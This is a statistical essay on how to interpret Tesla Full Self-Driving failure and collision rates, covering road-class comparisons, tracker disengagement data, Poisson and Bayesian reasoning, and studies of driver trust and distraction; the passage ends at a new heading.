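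| Road class | FSD rate, 2024 | FSD rate, 2025 | Change | Growth in FSD miles | Ratio to manual, 2024 | Ratio to manual, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.101 | 0.118 | +17% | 4.2 times | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Arterial | 0.241 | 0.144 | −40% | 4.9 times | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Urban collector | 0.672 | 0.383 | −43% | 5.4 times | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Local access | 1.039 | 0.597 | −43% | 6.1 times | 1.02 | 0.60 |

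Only the fall in major collisions on urban collectors is statistically significant. The highway increase could well be chance, and so could the falls on arterials and local roads, where FSD had just 10 and 14 major collisions in 2024. Minor collisions are more numerous, so the pattern is clearer. They barely changed on highways but fell by 40% to 43% on all three kinds of non-highway road, and each of those falls is statistically significant.

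On highways in 2024, FSD had fewer than half as many major collisions per mile as manual drivers, but on local roads it did no better than they did. By 2025, it compared with manual drivers almost as well on local roads as on highways. Manual drivers' collision rates hardly changed on most roads, so safer streets can't explain the shift.

The pooled rate understated this progress. It fell by only 20%, from 0.251 to 0.200 collisions per million miles, because owners were also doing a growing share of their FSD driving in town, where collisions are more frequent. On a fixed mix of roads, it would have fallen by 36%. A pooled rate can even rise while a system improves on every type of road, if drivers shift to harder roads quickly enough.

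The coverage explanation predicts this pattern, but growth in mileage alone can't account for it. FSD miles on highways also quadrupled, but the collision rate there didn't improve. If collisions followed the curve that Zheng and colleagues found for planning error, and training data grew in line with mileage, the rate would have fallen by about 24% on highways and 27% on urban collectors. Instead, it appeared to rise on highways and fell by 43% on urban collectors. This is only a rough check, because planning error isn't the same as collisions and customers' FSD miles aren't the same as training clips. Highway driving may also have been close to the limit of what more data could improve.

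The timing suggests that software updates lowered the collision rate. On urban collectors, FSD had 0.92 major collisions per million miles in the first half of 2024 and 0.50 from July to October. Most of the year-on-year fall therefore happened before version 13 came out at the end of 2024, and while mileage was flat at about 27 million urban miles in both the second and third quarters. The rate kept falling in 2025, but more slowly, while mileage grew fast. These quarterly rates are based on few collisions, 25 in the second quarter of 2024 and 13 in the third.

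Software and coverage are hard to separate because new training data reaches owners' cars only as new software. The 2024 updates may have worked better in town because Tesla had added more city clips, enlarged the neural network, or improved how it trained the network. The people supervising FSD also changed. Total mileage grew four and a half times, and newer users may drive in different places or take over sooner than early users.

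The data therefore support the narrower claim that FSD was relatively weak in town in early 2024 and that most of this weakness was gone by 2025. To show that coverage was the reason, Tesla would have to publish the share of clips from each road class used to train each version.

### When city streets had the newer software

For much of 2024, a single FSD version number covered two kinds of software. Teslas used an end-to-end network in cities and an older system, with rules written by engineers, on highways. Tesla did not change the highway software until the end of September 2024, according to *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving* (Hetzner, 2025).

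The best-known figures from this period come from the FSD Community Tracker, a site run by Elias Martinez where owners log their drives. It counts a disengagement as critical if the driver had to avoid an accident or prevent another unsafe act, such as running a red light or driving on the wrong side of the road. A disengagement because the car chose the wrong lane counts as non-critical. Some of the site's charts leave out highways "in order to show FSD-specific data", so two charts may cover different types of road.

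Because the cars used newer software in the city than on the highway, they could have started to perform better on city streets than on highways. The tracker's totals for all of version 12.5 don't show that reversal, but it could have occurred in a particular month or build.

| Software version | Highway miles per critical disengagement | City miles per critical disengagement | Highway figure divided by city figure |
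|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 85 | 21 | 4 |
| 13.2 | 724 | 40 | 18 |

Failure rates were higher in the city than on the highway in both versions, but the old highway software made the gap look much smaller than it later became. The fourfold gap in 2024 compared Tesla's network in the city with a mix of older and newer software on the highway, so it doesn't show that the network drove almost as well in the city as on the highway.

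Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, praised the jump from 85 to 724 highway miles as "exponential improvement". Electrek (2025) called this misleading because version 13 had, after years of delay, moved highway driving to the same kind of software used on city streets. Hetzner adds that version 13 ran only on cars with the newer computer, so the two rows also cover different cars.

The highway figure improved more than eightfold, while Tesla's major collision rate on highways showed no significant change. Both can be true because an attentive driver prevents most mistakes from becoming crashes. A big drop in interventions mainly means less work for the driver. It doesn't show that crashes, including those in which the driver failed, have become rarer.

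Combining disengagement and crash data also requires accounting for the mix of roads. In *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, Roth divides Tesla's figure of 5.3 million miles per major crash by the tracker's 1,950 miles per critical disengagement, and estimates that version 14 has about 2,700 critical disengagements for every major crash. But about 62% of the tracker's miles are in the city, while about 63% of Tesla's are on highways. Applying Tesla's 2025 rates to the tracker's mix of roads gives one major crash every 3.9 million miles, or about 2,000 critical disengagements per major crash. Adjusting only for the mix of roads therefore lowers the estimate by about a quarter.

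### From miles to trips and hours

Drivers plan individual trips rather than millions of miles. As an invented example, a commuter's car needs one intervention every 5,000 miles on the highway and one every 1,000 miles in the city, so the rate per mile is five times as high in the city. She drives 30 highway miles and 10 city miles a day, 240 days a year, averaging 60 mph on the highway and 20 mph in the city.

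| | Highway | City |
|---|---|---|
| Miles a year | 7,200 | 2,400 |
| Interventions a year | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Hours a year | 120 | 120 |
| Hours per intervention | 83 | 50 |

She can expect 3.8 interventions a year, or about one every 62 working days. The city accounts for a quarter of her miles and 62% of her interventions. In a month of 20 working days, she has about an 18% chance of having to intervene in the city at least once, so in most months she will see no sign that the system performs worse there.

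She drives a third as far in the city as on the highway, at a third of the speed, so she spends the same amount of time in both places. She has to take over five times as often per mile in the city, but only 1.7 times as often per hour.

Tesla's collision rates also differ less between road types when measured per hour instead of per mile. At the average speeds assumed earlier, from 60 mph on highways down to 15 mph on local roads, FSD has a major collision about every 142,000 hours on highways, 174,000 on arterials, 130,000 on urban collectors and 112,000 on local roads. The major collision rate on local roads is five times the highway rate per mile, but only about 1.3 times the highway rate per hour.

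Rates per mile are better for choosing a route or deciding where to switch the system on, because the distance to work stays the same however long the drive takes. Rates per hour are better for deciding how to spread attention over a drive. Judged by the hour, this commuter has little reason to relax on the highway, where she spends half her time and can expect more than a third of her interventions. If she switches the system off in the city, she avoids 2.4 interventions a year but has to drive those 2,400 miles herself, and whether that makes her safer depends on how often she makes mistakes on the same streets.

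## Deciding how far to trust a published failure rate

Published figures for how far FSD drives between failures range from about 25 miles to more than five million, mostly because people count different things as failures. Much of the remaining variation comes from chance, the choice of drivers and roads, and changes in the software. A reader can check each of these factors with simple arithmetic and a few questions.

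### What counts as a failure

The Next Web's *Musk says the ‘acid test’ for Tesla’s self-driving is sleeping through your commute* gives an average of about 25 miles between interventions but cites no source for it. It also reports 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles for Tesla's robotaxis in Austin. The other figures below come from the FSD Community Tracker, where owners log their drives, and from Tesla's European filing.

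| What counts | Where the figure comes from | Miles per failure |
|---|---|---|
| Any intervention | The Next Web | About 25 |
| Critical disengagement | Tracker, version 14.3 | 1,750 |
| Any crash reported to the regulator | Tesla's robotaxis in Austin | 57,000 |
| Major or minor collision | Tesla's filing, 2025 | 1.2 million |
| Major collision | Tesla's filing, 2025 | 5.0 million |

The last figure is 200,000 times the first, but the figures don't contradict each other. Comparing two rows can mislead, though. The Next Web, for example, compares the robotaxis' 57,000 miles per crash with the 5.3 million that Tesla advertises for supervised driving. But the robotaxi figure includes crashes too mild to set off an airbag, and it comes from a single city, whereas most supervised miles are on highways.

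The article also puts the robotaxis' crash rate at about four times the human average on Tesla's safety page. But the only human average it quotes is 660,000 miles per major collision, which would make the robotaxis' rate almost 12 times the human one. A ratio of four would require a human average of about 230,000 miles per collision.

Police records use yet another definition of a crash. According to NHTSA, an airbag deployed in only 18% of police-reported crashes in 2021, so counting only airbag crashes multiplies the miles per crash by more than five. Tesla cites NHTSA's estimates that 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of injury crashes go unreported. About 72% of police-reported crashes involve only property damage, so roughly 220 crashes happen for every 100 in the records. If a car logs every minor crash, comparing its log with police records will make it look worse than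 it is relative to human drivers.

### The five seconds before a collision

Tesla counts any collision within five seconds of FSD being active, so its figures include crashes in which the driver takes the wheel, or the system disengages, at the last moment. At 70 mph, a car travels about 156 metres in five seconds.

Tesla's rule would attribute a collision to manual driving if FSD turned onto the wrong side of a divided road and the driver took over at once, looked for a gap in the median, and hit an oncoming car eight seconds later. The safety engineer Philip Koopman objects to the rule for this reason (Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*), and points out that NHTSA's crash reporting order uses a 30-second window. But a longer window could also blame FSD for a crash the driver caused, such as hitting a bollard half a minute after switching FSD off at an exit.

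Tesla could settle the matter by publishing its rates for several windows. Until it does, readers can estimate how many crashes the short window would have to exclude to eliminate FSD's advantage. At manual rates, the miles that owners drove with FSD in 2025 would have produced about 752 major collisions. Tesla counted 382, so the window would have to exclude about 370 more, nearly as many as Tesla counted. That seems unlikely, but a smaller number could still reduce the advantage noticeably.

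### How much could be chance

Even with a fixed definition and an unchanging system, the number of collisions varies from one period to the next. Let *μ* be the number expected over some distance. Divide the distance into *n* short stretches, each with a chance *μ*/*n* of a collision, and assume that the stretches are independent. The chance of no collision anywhere is (1 − *μ*/*n*)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−*μ*), or 2.718 to the power −*μ*, as the stretches get shorter. Counting the ways in which exactly *k* stretches could have a collision gives the Poisson formula:

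*P*(*k*) = exp(−*μ*) × *μ*ᵏ / *k*!, where *k*! means 1 × 2 × … × *k*.

A 95% interval contains the values of *μ* that fit the observed count reasonably well. For FSD's 49 major collisions on local roads in 2025, it works like this:

1. Find the *μ* at which 49 or more collisions would occur only 2.5% of the time. It is 36.3.
2. Find the *μ* at which 49 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. It is 64.8.
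3. Divide both by the 82.1 million miles driven. The interval runs from 0.44 to 0.79 collisions per million miles.

Adding and subtracting twice the square root of the count gives a quick approximate interval, here 49 ± 14, or 0.43 to 0.77 per million miles. The manual rate of 1.00 lies well outside that interval, so chance alone is a poor explanation for FSD's lower rate.

The formula assumes that collisions don't bunch together on bad days. If they don't, the variance of the daily counts should be about equal to their mean. Tesla reports a variance-to-mean ratio of 1.05 for FSD on local roads, but with only one collision every six days, moderate bunching would be hard to detect. For manual driving on highways the ratio was 3.66, so Tesla switched to a model that allows for more variation.

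Rates from shorter periods are less reliable. On local roads, FSD had 0.24 major collisions per million miles in the first quarter of 2025 and 1.16 in October, an apparent fivefold rise, but these rates are based on only 4 and 15 collisions. If the true rate had been constant all year, differences this large among the first three quarters and October would occur only about 1% of the time. But Tesla publishes rates for four road classes, and the chance of seeing such unlikely differences in at least one of them is about 5%. The October rate is worth asking Tesla about, but it doesn't establish that the system got worse.

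### When nobody has seen a failure

With no failures, the Poisson formula reduces to exp(−*μ*), which falls to 5% when *μ* is about 3. The rule of three follows from this. After *N* miles without a failure, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*N* per mile, at 95% confidence.

FSD had no major collisions in 3.4 million arterial miles in early 2024. The rule puts the upper limit at 0.88 per million miles, while manual drivers had 0.59 on the same class of road that quarter. A perfect record was therefore compatible with a system worse than the drivers it assisted. (Tesla gives a limit of 1.08, because its interval leaves only 2.5% at the upper end.)

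Tesla also reports no collisions "due to FSD (Supervised) performance" in 793,000 miles of European testing. The 95% upper limit on the true rate is then 3.8 per million miles. European owners driving by hand have 0.62 major collisions per million miles on local roads, so they would average about half a collision over the same distance and would probably also have none. Tesla also decides which collisions were "due to" the system and therefore count.

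The same caution applies to GM's claim, which Koopman quotes, of no at-fault crashes in 700 million hands-free miles with Super Cruise. The rule of three would put the upper limit at one at-fault crash per 233 million miles. As Koopman notes, at-fault crashes aren't the same as all crashes, so this figure isn't comparable to Tesla's.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used this reasoning in *Driving to Safety* (2016) to calculate how far self-driving cars must travel to demonstrate their safety. The US then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Self-driving cars would have to cover 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

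Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes far longer. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of deaths, so the estimate requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At the death rate for human drivers, that means 8.8 billion miles, or four centuries of driving for the same hundred cars.

Tesla's customers can cover such distances. They passed 10 billion miles with FSD in May 2026, according to The Next Web. But Tesla's safety report doesn't count deaths separately, so we can't use the mileage to answer Kalra and Paddock's question. At FSD's 2025 rate, owners would have to drive about 160 million miles on local roads to have 96 major collisions, twice what they drove there in the ten months.

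### The tracker's peak at version 14.1

When version 14.1 came out, the tracker's headline figure jumped to more than 9,000 miles per critical disengagement, about 20 times the figure for version 13. It then fell to between 1,500 and 2,000. Roth argues in a blog post that the peak was due to too little data and that the software hadn't got worse.

| Version | Miles per critical disengagement | City miles per critical disengagement | Drives with a critical disengagement | Drives with any disengagement |
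|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.2 | 444 | 217 | 3.5% | 19.8% |
| 14.1 | 9,263 | 4,109 | 0.2% | 15.9% |
| 14.2 | 1,642 | 696 | 1.1% | 16.9% |
| 14.3 | 1,750 | 853 | 1.0% | 35.5% |

These numbers come from Roth's published code, which doesn't always match his text. He describes the peak as 9,300 city miles, but in the code 9,263 is the figure for all roads and the city figure is 4,109. He also calls the peak's 95% interval "extremely wide", but the code plots it from 9,138 to 9,388. An interval that narrow would require about 21,000 critical disengagements and nearly 200 million miles, which a few hundred volunteers can't have driven. The plotted interval therefore leaves out the uncertainty that comes from having few events.

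Roth's main evidence is that the share of drives without a critical disengagement "barely moves" across version 14, going from 99.8% to 98.9%. But this means the share of drives with one rose from 0.2% to 1.1%. That is a factor of 5.5, almost exactly the factor by which the miles figure fell, so both measures show the same decline.

He rejects the claim that new users diluted the data, because leaving out testers with under 50 miles changes no version's result by more than half a percentage point. The relative change is still large for version 14.1, where 0.6% of all drives had a critical disengagement, three times the share among testers with at least 50 miles.

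Roth tests whether the software got worse by comparing results across versions 13 and 14 for the 17 testers who had usable data on both. On average, they did slightly better on 14. But this doesn't show whether the software got worse between 14.1 and 14.2, when the fall took place.

The small sample probably explains part of the peak. But if the true average had been 1,642 miles between critical disengagements, the expected number in 9,263 miles would be 5.6, and the chance of one or none would be about 2%. The early testers, or the roads they drove, probably differed from the later ones too. Version 14.1 went only to early-access users, while 14.2 came with a free trial for about 1.5 million cars. The later figures are the better guide for an ordinary owner, but Roth's data are also consistent with 14.2 being somewhat worse than 14.1.

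The tracker's older figures have also changed. Fortune (2025) reported in January that the tracker showed 40 city miles per critical disengagement for version 13.2 and 21 for version 12.5. In Roth's data, the figures are 217 and 129. Version 12.5 was already old by that January, so new drives probably don't explain its sixfold rise. The two sources may filter or average the drives differently. The large gap between city and highway in those early figures is therefore less trustworthy than the collision rates in Tesla's filing.

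Failure rates also vary with where people drive. Roth reports 80 miles per critical disengagement in Oregon, 345 in California and 2,524 in Texas. For states with no critical disengagements, he treats the plotted mileage, apparently the total logged there, as a lower bound. By the rule of three, the lower bound should be a third of that mileage. Tennessee's lower bound then falls from 5,021 miles to about 1,700, below the tracker's average for version 14.

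Volunteers also have reasons to leave the system on. They log problems on the car's screen as they drive, and the site recognises its top contributors every week, according to a second article by Fortune (2025). The FSD Community Tracker ranks testers by their share of drives without a disengagement. Tesla has a streak counter, which resets when the driver takes over. InsideEVs' *Critics Slam Tesla's Gamification Of FSD As Driver Hits 25,000-Mile Streak* reports that some owners protect a streak by pressing the park button or unbuckling their seat belt instead of taking over. A driver who lets the car pass a do-not-enter sign to save a streak makes the software look better than it is.

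### A forecast from six points

Roth predicts that around 2031 FSD will reach 48,000 miles per critical disengagement, the level at which he believes Waymo removed its safety drivers. He assumes that the figure will keep doubling every 0.97 years.

Roth mentions 93 software builds, but the forecast is based on six points, and the last one has half the weight. That point, 1,950 miles for version 14 as a whole, is higher than the figure for either 14.2 or 14.3, so it probably includes the 14.1 peak that he calls unreliable.

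His range of 2030 to 2033 is also too narrow for his own model. He says the 90% prediction interval spans a factor of about 100 by 2032, which equals more than six years of growth at his rate. The code also dates build 13.2.9 to mid-2024, but Fortune reports that it came out in May 2025. Refitting the curve with the right date changes the doubling time by less than 1%.

The target is the weakest part of Roth's forecast. Roth takes Waymo's 30,000 city miles per disengagement and converts it to a figure for all roads. If city miles are compared with city miles, FSD version 14.3 is at 853 and has to improve 35-fold, not 25-fold, which adds about half a year to the forecast. More importantly, a Tesla owner's judgement of which disengagements were critical isn't the same measure as a company's record of its trained safety drivers. The six data points show that FSD improved a great deal between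 2022 and 2026, but they give little reason to believe any particular date for unsupervised driving.

### A rate for the car and driver together

A dangerous mistake that the driver corrects leaves no collision behind. In simplified form, and leaving out crashes that other people cause,

collisions per mile = dangerous mistakes per mile × share of mistakes the driver fails to correct.

Two cars can have the same published collision rate even if one makes dangerous mistakes far more often. In an invented example, the first car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles, and its driver fails to catch one in 2,000 of them. The second makes one every 10,000 miles, but its driver has grown used to it driving well and fails to catch one in 200. Both cars crash once every two million miles, but a driver who reads a message at the wheel would be much safer in the second.

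In its filing, Tesla attributes its low collision figures to an "integrated safety approach" that includes the driver's ability to take over and the monitoring that keeps drivers attentive. The published rate therefore depends on the driver as well as the car, so an owner who watches the road less closely than the average owner should expect a worse one.

Collision and disengagement rates are more informative together. If drivers had stopped correcting the software's mistakes, disengagements would have fallen but collisions would have risen. Tesla says both have fallen as use has grown, and its collision data support this for driving off the highway. Declines in both rates are better evidence that the software is improving than a decline in either alone.

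### Easy miles and careful owners

Comparing FSD with manual driving on the same class of road still leaves drivers free to choose when to use it. Tesla lists four things that its fleet-wide comparisons don't control for:

- traffic density and congestion
- weather and the condition of the road surface
- time of day and lighting
- the complexity of the situation, such as unprotected turns, merging in heavy traffic, and construction zones

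Suppose the collision rate on a town street is 0.5 per million miles in dry weather and 1.5 in rain, with or without FSD. If 10% of FSD miles and 25% of manual miles are in the rain, FSD will have 0.60 collisions per million miles and manual driving 0.75. FSD will appear 20% safer only because a smaller share of its miles was in the rain.

Koopman makes this argument about sun glare, which makes driving hard for people and can also cause FSD to switch off. But selection would have to be extreme to explain the whole gap. For selection alone to halve the collision rate, a quarter of manual miles would have to be five times as dangerous as the rest, and owners would have to never use FSD in those conditions.

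The drivers in the two groups may differ, as well as the miles they drive. Tesla's figures for manual driving cover 25 billion miles in all its cars with active safety features, including cars whose owners never bought FSD. For its study of lane changes, Tesla limited the manual group to cars with the newer computer whose owners had turned the FSD option on. The same restriction would make the collision comparison fairer. Tesla could also use the free trial to compare all collisions in the same cars before and during the trial month, whether FSD was on or off.

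Two of Koopman's other criticisms are right. Cars over 12 years old make a poor baseline for a new Tesla, and the "U.S. average" includes vehicles in crashes that led to a tow but set off no airbag, while Tesla's own count leaves such crashes out. Both objections apply to the advertised multiples but hardly affect the comparison between Teslas with FSD on and off. Using Tesla's figures, Koopman puts FSD's advantage in that comparison at 1.8 times on highways, though he doesn't consider the analysis sound.

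He also argues that the worst crashes can destroy the equipment that reports them. This would hide crashes in manually driven Teslas too, so it matters most when comparing Teslas with other makes. He cites Teslas' unremarkable insurance records as well, but only about 7% of the miles in Tesla's 2025 comparison were driven with FSD on, so even a large benefit would be hard to see in insurance claims.

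Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet the "most direct and statistically valid" one because the same equipment records both kinds of driving. It admits that its national average involves assumptions that could skew the result either way, but calls the benefit of FSD "clear and undeniable". Koopman concludes that the report shows nothing useful about FSD's safety in practice.

Adjusted for road class, FSD's collision rate is 0.51 times the manual rate. If easier miles accounted for a 20% difference and a longer window added 20% more crashes, the ratio would be about 0.76. Supervised FSD would still have a lower collision rate than manual driving, but differences between owners could more easily cancel out the smaller advantage. These figures don't measure how the car would perform without a driver supervising it.

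### New software and old numbers

Tesla's figures by road class end in October 2025. Since then, owners have received several releases of version 14, and a few have received version 15. Evidence about a new version accumulates slowly. If an update halved the rate of major collisions on local roads, Tesla would need roughly 38 million miles of driving on those roads to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. At the October 2025 pace, that would take about three months, and Tesla may release another update by then.

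Updates can also make a system worse. Between versions 14.2 and 14.3, the share of logged drives with any disengagement rose from 17% to 36%, although critical disengagements stayed about as common. Roth blames build 14.3.2 and says performance was already recovering in the next build. Build 14.3.2 also introduced a way to record the reason for a disengagement, which alone may have raised the count.

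An old failure rate is still a reasonable starting point after a minor software update, but it is a much weaker guide after a change like version 13, in which Tesla replaced its highway software.

### What official records add

American carmakers have had to report certain crashes to NHTSA since 2021, under terms set since 16 June 2025 by the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). The order covers every maker of supervised systems, and companies can't choose which qualifying crashes to report. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* says the amendment kept the basic structure but eased some duties. According to a 2026 NHTSA statement, a tow by itself now makes a crash reportable only for automated driving systems, not supervised ones, so counts from before and after June 2025 are not directly comparable.

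The order doesn't collect mileage, so it doesn't produce failure rates. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counts 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in July 2026, the most in any month. The record could be due to worse software, more driving or both.

Sources can also differ in how they classify driving systems and roads. In earlier reports, companies sometimes labelled a supervised system as an automated one, or the reverse, and NHTSA is still working with them on corrections. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a personal newsletter, counts 414 non-highway crashes in which airbags deployed in the first nine months of 2026, up 186% on the year before, which implies about 145 in the same months of 2025. Tesla's filing has 206 for that 2025 period, even though it counts only cars with the newer computer. The two sources probably draw the line between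 highways and other roads differently, so dividing crashes from one by miles from the other could give a misleading rate.

California has required companies that test automated cars on its public roads to report each year how far they drove and when the system disengaged. Each company has had some freedom to decide which disengagements count, and a company that tests on difficult streets looks worse than one that stays on easy roads. In 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing these reports with more specific ones on events such as system failures and cars that come to a halt in traffic. The testing rules don't cover supervised systems in customers' cars, so neither the old reports nor the new ones would give a failure rate for FSD as owners use it.

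## What drivers learn from their own driving, and what they miss

A driver who takes the same roads every day can learn things that published failure rates don't include, such as how the car handles the awkward junction near her house. But serious failures are rare, so nearly everything she sees is the system driving well. This affects both what she believes about the car and how closely she watches it.

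### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a system averages one critical failure every 2,000 city miles. In 500 city miles, the expected number is 0.25, so the chance of seeing none is exp(−0.25), or about 0.78. If 1,000 owners each drive that far, about 779 will see no critical failure, 195 will see one and 26 will see more than one. These owners may disagree strongly about how well the same system drives in town.

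The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a record with no failures. To decide how to drive, an owner also needs a best estimate of that rate, which Bayesian updating provides by combining her starting guess with what she has seen since. Let *λ* be the number of critical failures per city mile.

1. Before driving, she gives each possible value of *λ* a weight of exp(−500*λ*). Small values get the most weight, and the average is one failure in 500 miles.
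2. If the rate is *λ*, the chance of driving *N* miles without a failure is exp(−*Nλ*).
3. Multiplying the two gives each value a new weight of exp(−(500 + *N*)*λ*).
4. This is the same curve with 500 + *N* in place of 500, so the new average is one failure in 500 + *N* miles.

After 1,000 city miles without a failure, her best guess is 1 failure in 1,500 miles. Each failure she sees adds one to the numerator, so a single failure in those 1,000 miles would raise her estimate to 2 in 1,500, or 1 in 750.

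Suppose she has also driven 9,000 highway miles without a failure and adds them to her 1,500 city miles. Her best guess for the city becomes one failure in 10,500 miles, which is one-seventh of the rate her city driving justifies. She would put the chance of a failure in her next 500 city miles at about 5%, rather than the 25% she would estimate from her city record alone.

Her arithmetic is correct, but she has assumed that highway and city miles are interchangeable. She can use highway miles to judge the system in the city if she knows how the two failure rates are related. If the system fails *r* times as often per mile in the city, 9,000 highway miles without a failure give her as much evidence about city driving as 9,000/*r* city miles without one.

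| City failure rate compared with highway | 9,000 highway miles count as | Best guess for the city |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 9,000 city miles | One failure in 10,500 miles |
| 3.3 times as high | 2,700 city miles | One in 4,200 |
| 18 times as high | 500 city miles | One in 2,000 |
| Unknown, so she leaves them out | None | One in 1,500 |

The ratio of 3.3 comes from FSD's major collisions on urban collectors and highways in 2025, and the ratio of 18 comes from critical disengagements that owners logged with version 13.2. An owner can't know which ratio fits her own car better, so it is safer to keep the two records separate.

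A driver can make the same mistake within a city. A thousand miles in dry daylight are weak evidence of how the car will perform in rain at night, and they may include only a few unprotected left turns. If she always takes over before those turns, she has no evidence of how the car handles them.

### Rules about places

Drivers learn where their cars have trouble. Perry and Ammari (2026), in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, interviewed 16 American owners who had driven their cars for at least six months. Twelve had Teslas, most with an early test version of FSD, so newer software may have fixed some of the faults they describe.

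Several owners were comfortable using the system on a familiar highway commute. One avoided it on crowded tourist streets, such as a boardwalk where people kept crossing. Another had learned to step in when he left the highway for a rural road, because the car was slow to respond to a 35 mph limit. A third usually took over at complicated junctions, where he had seen the car start to take the wrong road.

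Rules like these can be more useful than a general impression of the system, because a driver may pass the same junction forty times a month. Suppose the car fails on one pass in 20 at one junction in ten, and on one pass in 5,000 at the rest.

If the car fails once at a particular junction, the chance that this is a bad one rises from 10% to about 97%:

(0.1 × 1/20) / (0.1 × 1/20 + 0.9 × 1/5,000) ≈ 0.97

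If the car passes forty times without a failure, the chance falls from 10% to about 1.4%. So she can learn a good deal about one junction from a month of commuting if failures cluster, as the repeated incidents in Joppa suggest they sometimes do. She learns much less about a junction across town, or about her usual one in conditions she hasn't met.

Perry and Ammari recruited 16 owners, 13 of them men, through social media, a volunteer platform and flyers at charging stations. People who answer such invitations probably think about their cars more than most owners do. The interviews show what kinds of rules drivers make, but not how many drivers make them or whether the rules prevent crashes.

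### Theories that owners can't check

The owners also tried to explain why their cars failed. One thought his car stopped in busy streets because there were too many vehicles and pedestrians. Perry and Ammari describe this as the system becoming "overwhelmed". Another, who had driven across North Dakota and Montana, thought the system struggled because the empty roads gave it too little input. One owner's car had swerved around a deer but driven through potholes and large boxes. Another believed his car wouldn't avoid "anything that does not look like a cone".

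A wrong theory about why the car fails does little harm on roads where the driver already knows what the car will do, but it can mislead her when she uses it to predict the car's behaviour somewhere new. For example, a car might stop in a crowd because it is overloaded or because it was trained on too few similar scenes. A driver who assumes overload would relax at an almost empty junction with an unusual signal, while one who suspects thin training data would watch more closely.

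The owners had almost no way to find out which explanation was right. Only one shared her car's data logs with the researchers. She could request them because she lived in California, but she had never looked at them before. Another owner repeatedly pressed a button to send Tesla recordings of his car jerking at the gravel road to his home. The car later handled the road better, but he couldn't tell whether his recordings had helped.

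Drivers found sudden braking for no apparent reason especially hard to explain. One suspected the shadows of overpasses, and another said he had no idea what triggered it. Without knowing the cause, they couldn't work out where to expect it.

Perry and Ammari suggest that the difficult places all differ from the ordinary roads on which the system was presumably trained. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the interviews can't confirm it, because roundabouts, fog and construction zones are also difficult for other reasons, and none of the owners knew what was in the training data.

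### How beliefs change with use

Researchers have studied these changes most closely with adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and following distance but doesn't steer. In *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control* (2013), Beggiato and Krems gave 51 people one of three descriptions of such a system. One was realistic and listed every potential failure, another left the failures out, and the third added failures that would never happen. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of simulated highway three times within six weeks.

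The dissertation *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation* reports that experience brought drivers' mental models closer to how the system really worked, even when those models started out incorrect or incomplete. Drivers who weren't told about the system's problems trusted it more at first, but their trust fell steadily as they ran into its limits. The dissertation concludes that trial and error alone isn't enough to produce stable trust.

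This kind of learning could also lead drivers to drop warnings they need. Drivers who have heard about imaginary failures become more realistic by dropping warnings that never came true. But a driver who has heard, correctly, that her car may fail to detect a stationary truck can go 10,000 miles without encountering one. She can't tell from her experience that this warning is true, so she may drop it too.

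Drivers' trust can also settle long before they have useful evidence about rare failures. In an on-road study, *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, 15 drivers new to adaptive cruise control (ACC) took a test car out ten times. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports that their trust levelled off by the fifth drive. If each drive covered 20 city miles and the system failed once every 2,000 miles on average, only about 5% of drivers would have seen a failure by the end of that drive.

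### Four weeks with a Volvo

For *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), researchers at IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent 2017 Volvo S90s to 29 people around Boston for four weeks each. They recorded what the drivers did as they got used to Pilot Assist, a supervised system that steers within the lane and controls speed. Analysts noted from the video when drivers used a phone, operated the car's controls, ate, groomed themselves or did something similar with their hands and eyes.

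Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the project, without a request from the researchers, which split the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before the first update, group B between the two, and group C after both. The percentages below are shares of driving time on limited-access roads at more than 25 mph.

| Group | Hours with Pilot Assist on, weeks 1–2 and 3–4 | Distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Distracted when driving by hand, weeks 1–2 and 3–4 |
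|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 1.6 and 1.0 | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% and 16.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 2.4 and 0.6 | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% and 9.6% |
| C (9 drivers) | 18.0 and 7.9 | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% and 18.7% |

In the first two weeks, groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist on than when driving manually. In the next two weeks, their distraction rates with Pilot Assist more than tripled and exceeded their rates when driving manually. Group C was distracted about a third of the time with Pilot Assist throughout, roughly twice as much as when driving manually.

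The evidence for the tripling is weaker than it looks because groups A and B hardly used the system. Group B's 24.7% amounts to about nine minutes of distraction among ten drivers. Nearly all of it was eating, grooming and similar activities, and the group's use of phones and screens with Pilot Assist on fell. The increase in overall distraction was statistically significant for group B but not for group A.

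Group C supplied far more data than groups A and B, but it also differed from them in several ways, any of which could have contributed to its drivers' distraction. Its drivers had different software and drove about twice as much. Their training emphasised the system's benefits, while groups A and B heard more about its limits. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), a journal version of the study, suggests that long exposure to roads where the system works well may explain why group C's distraction appeared so early.

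The trial shows that two weeks of good behaviour may not predict how drivers behave in the next two. Because the analysis covered only highway driving, it can't show whether drivers stay more alert when they leave the highway.

### Getting better at answering alerts

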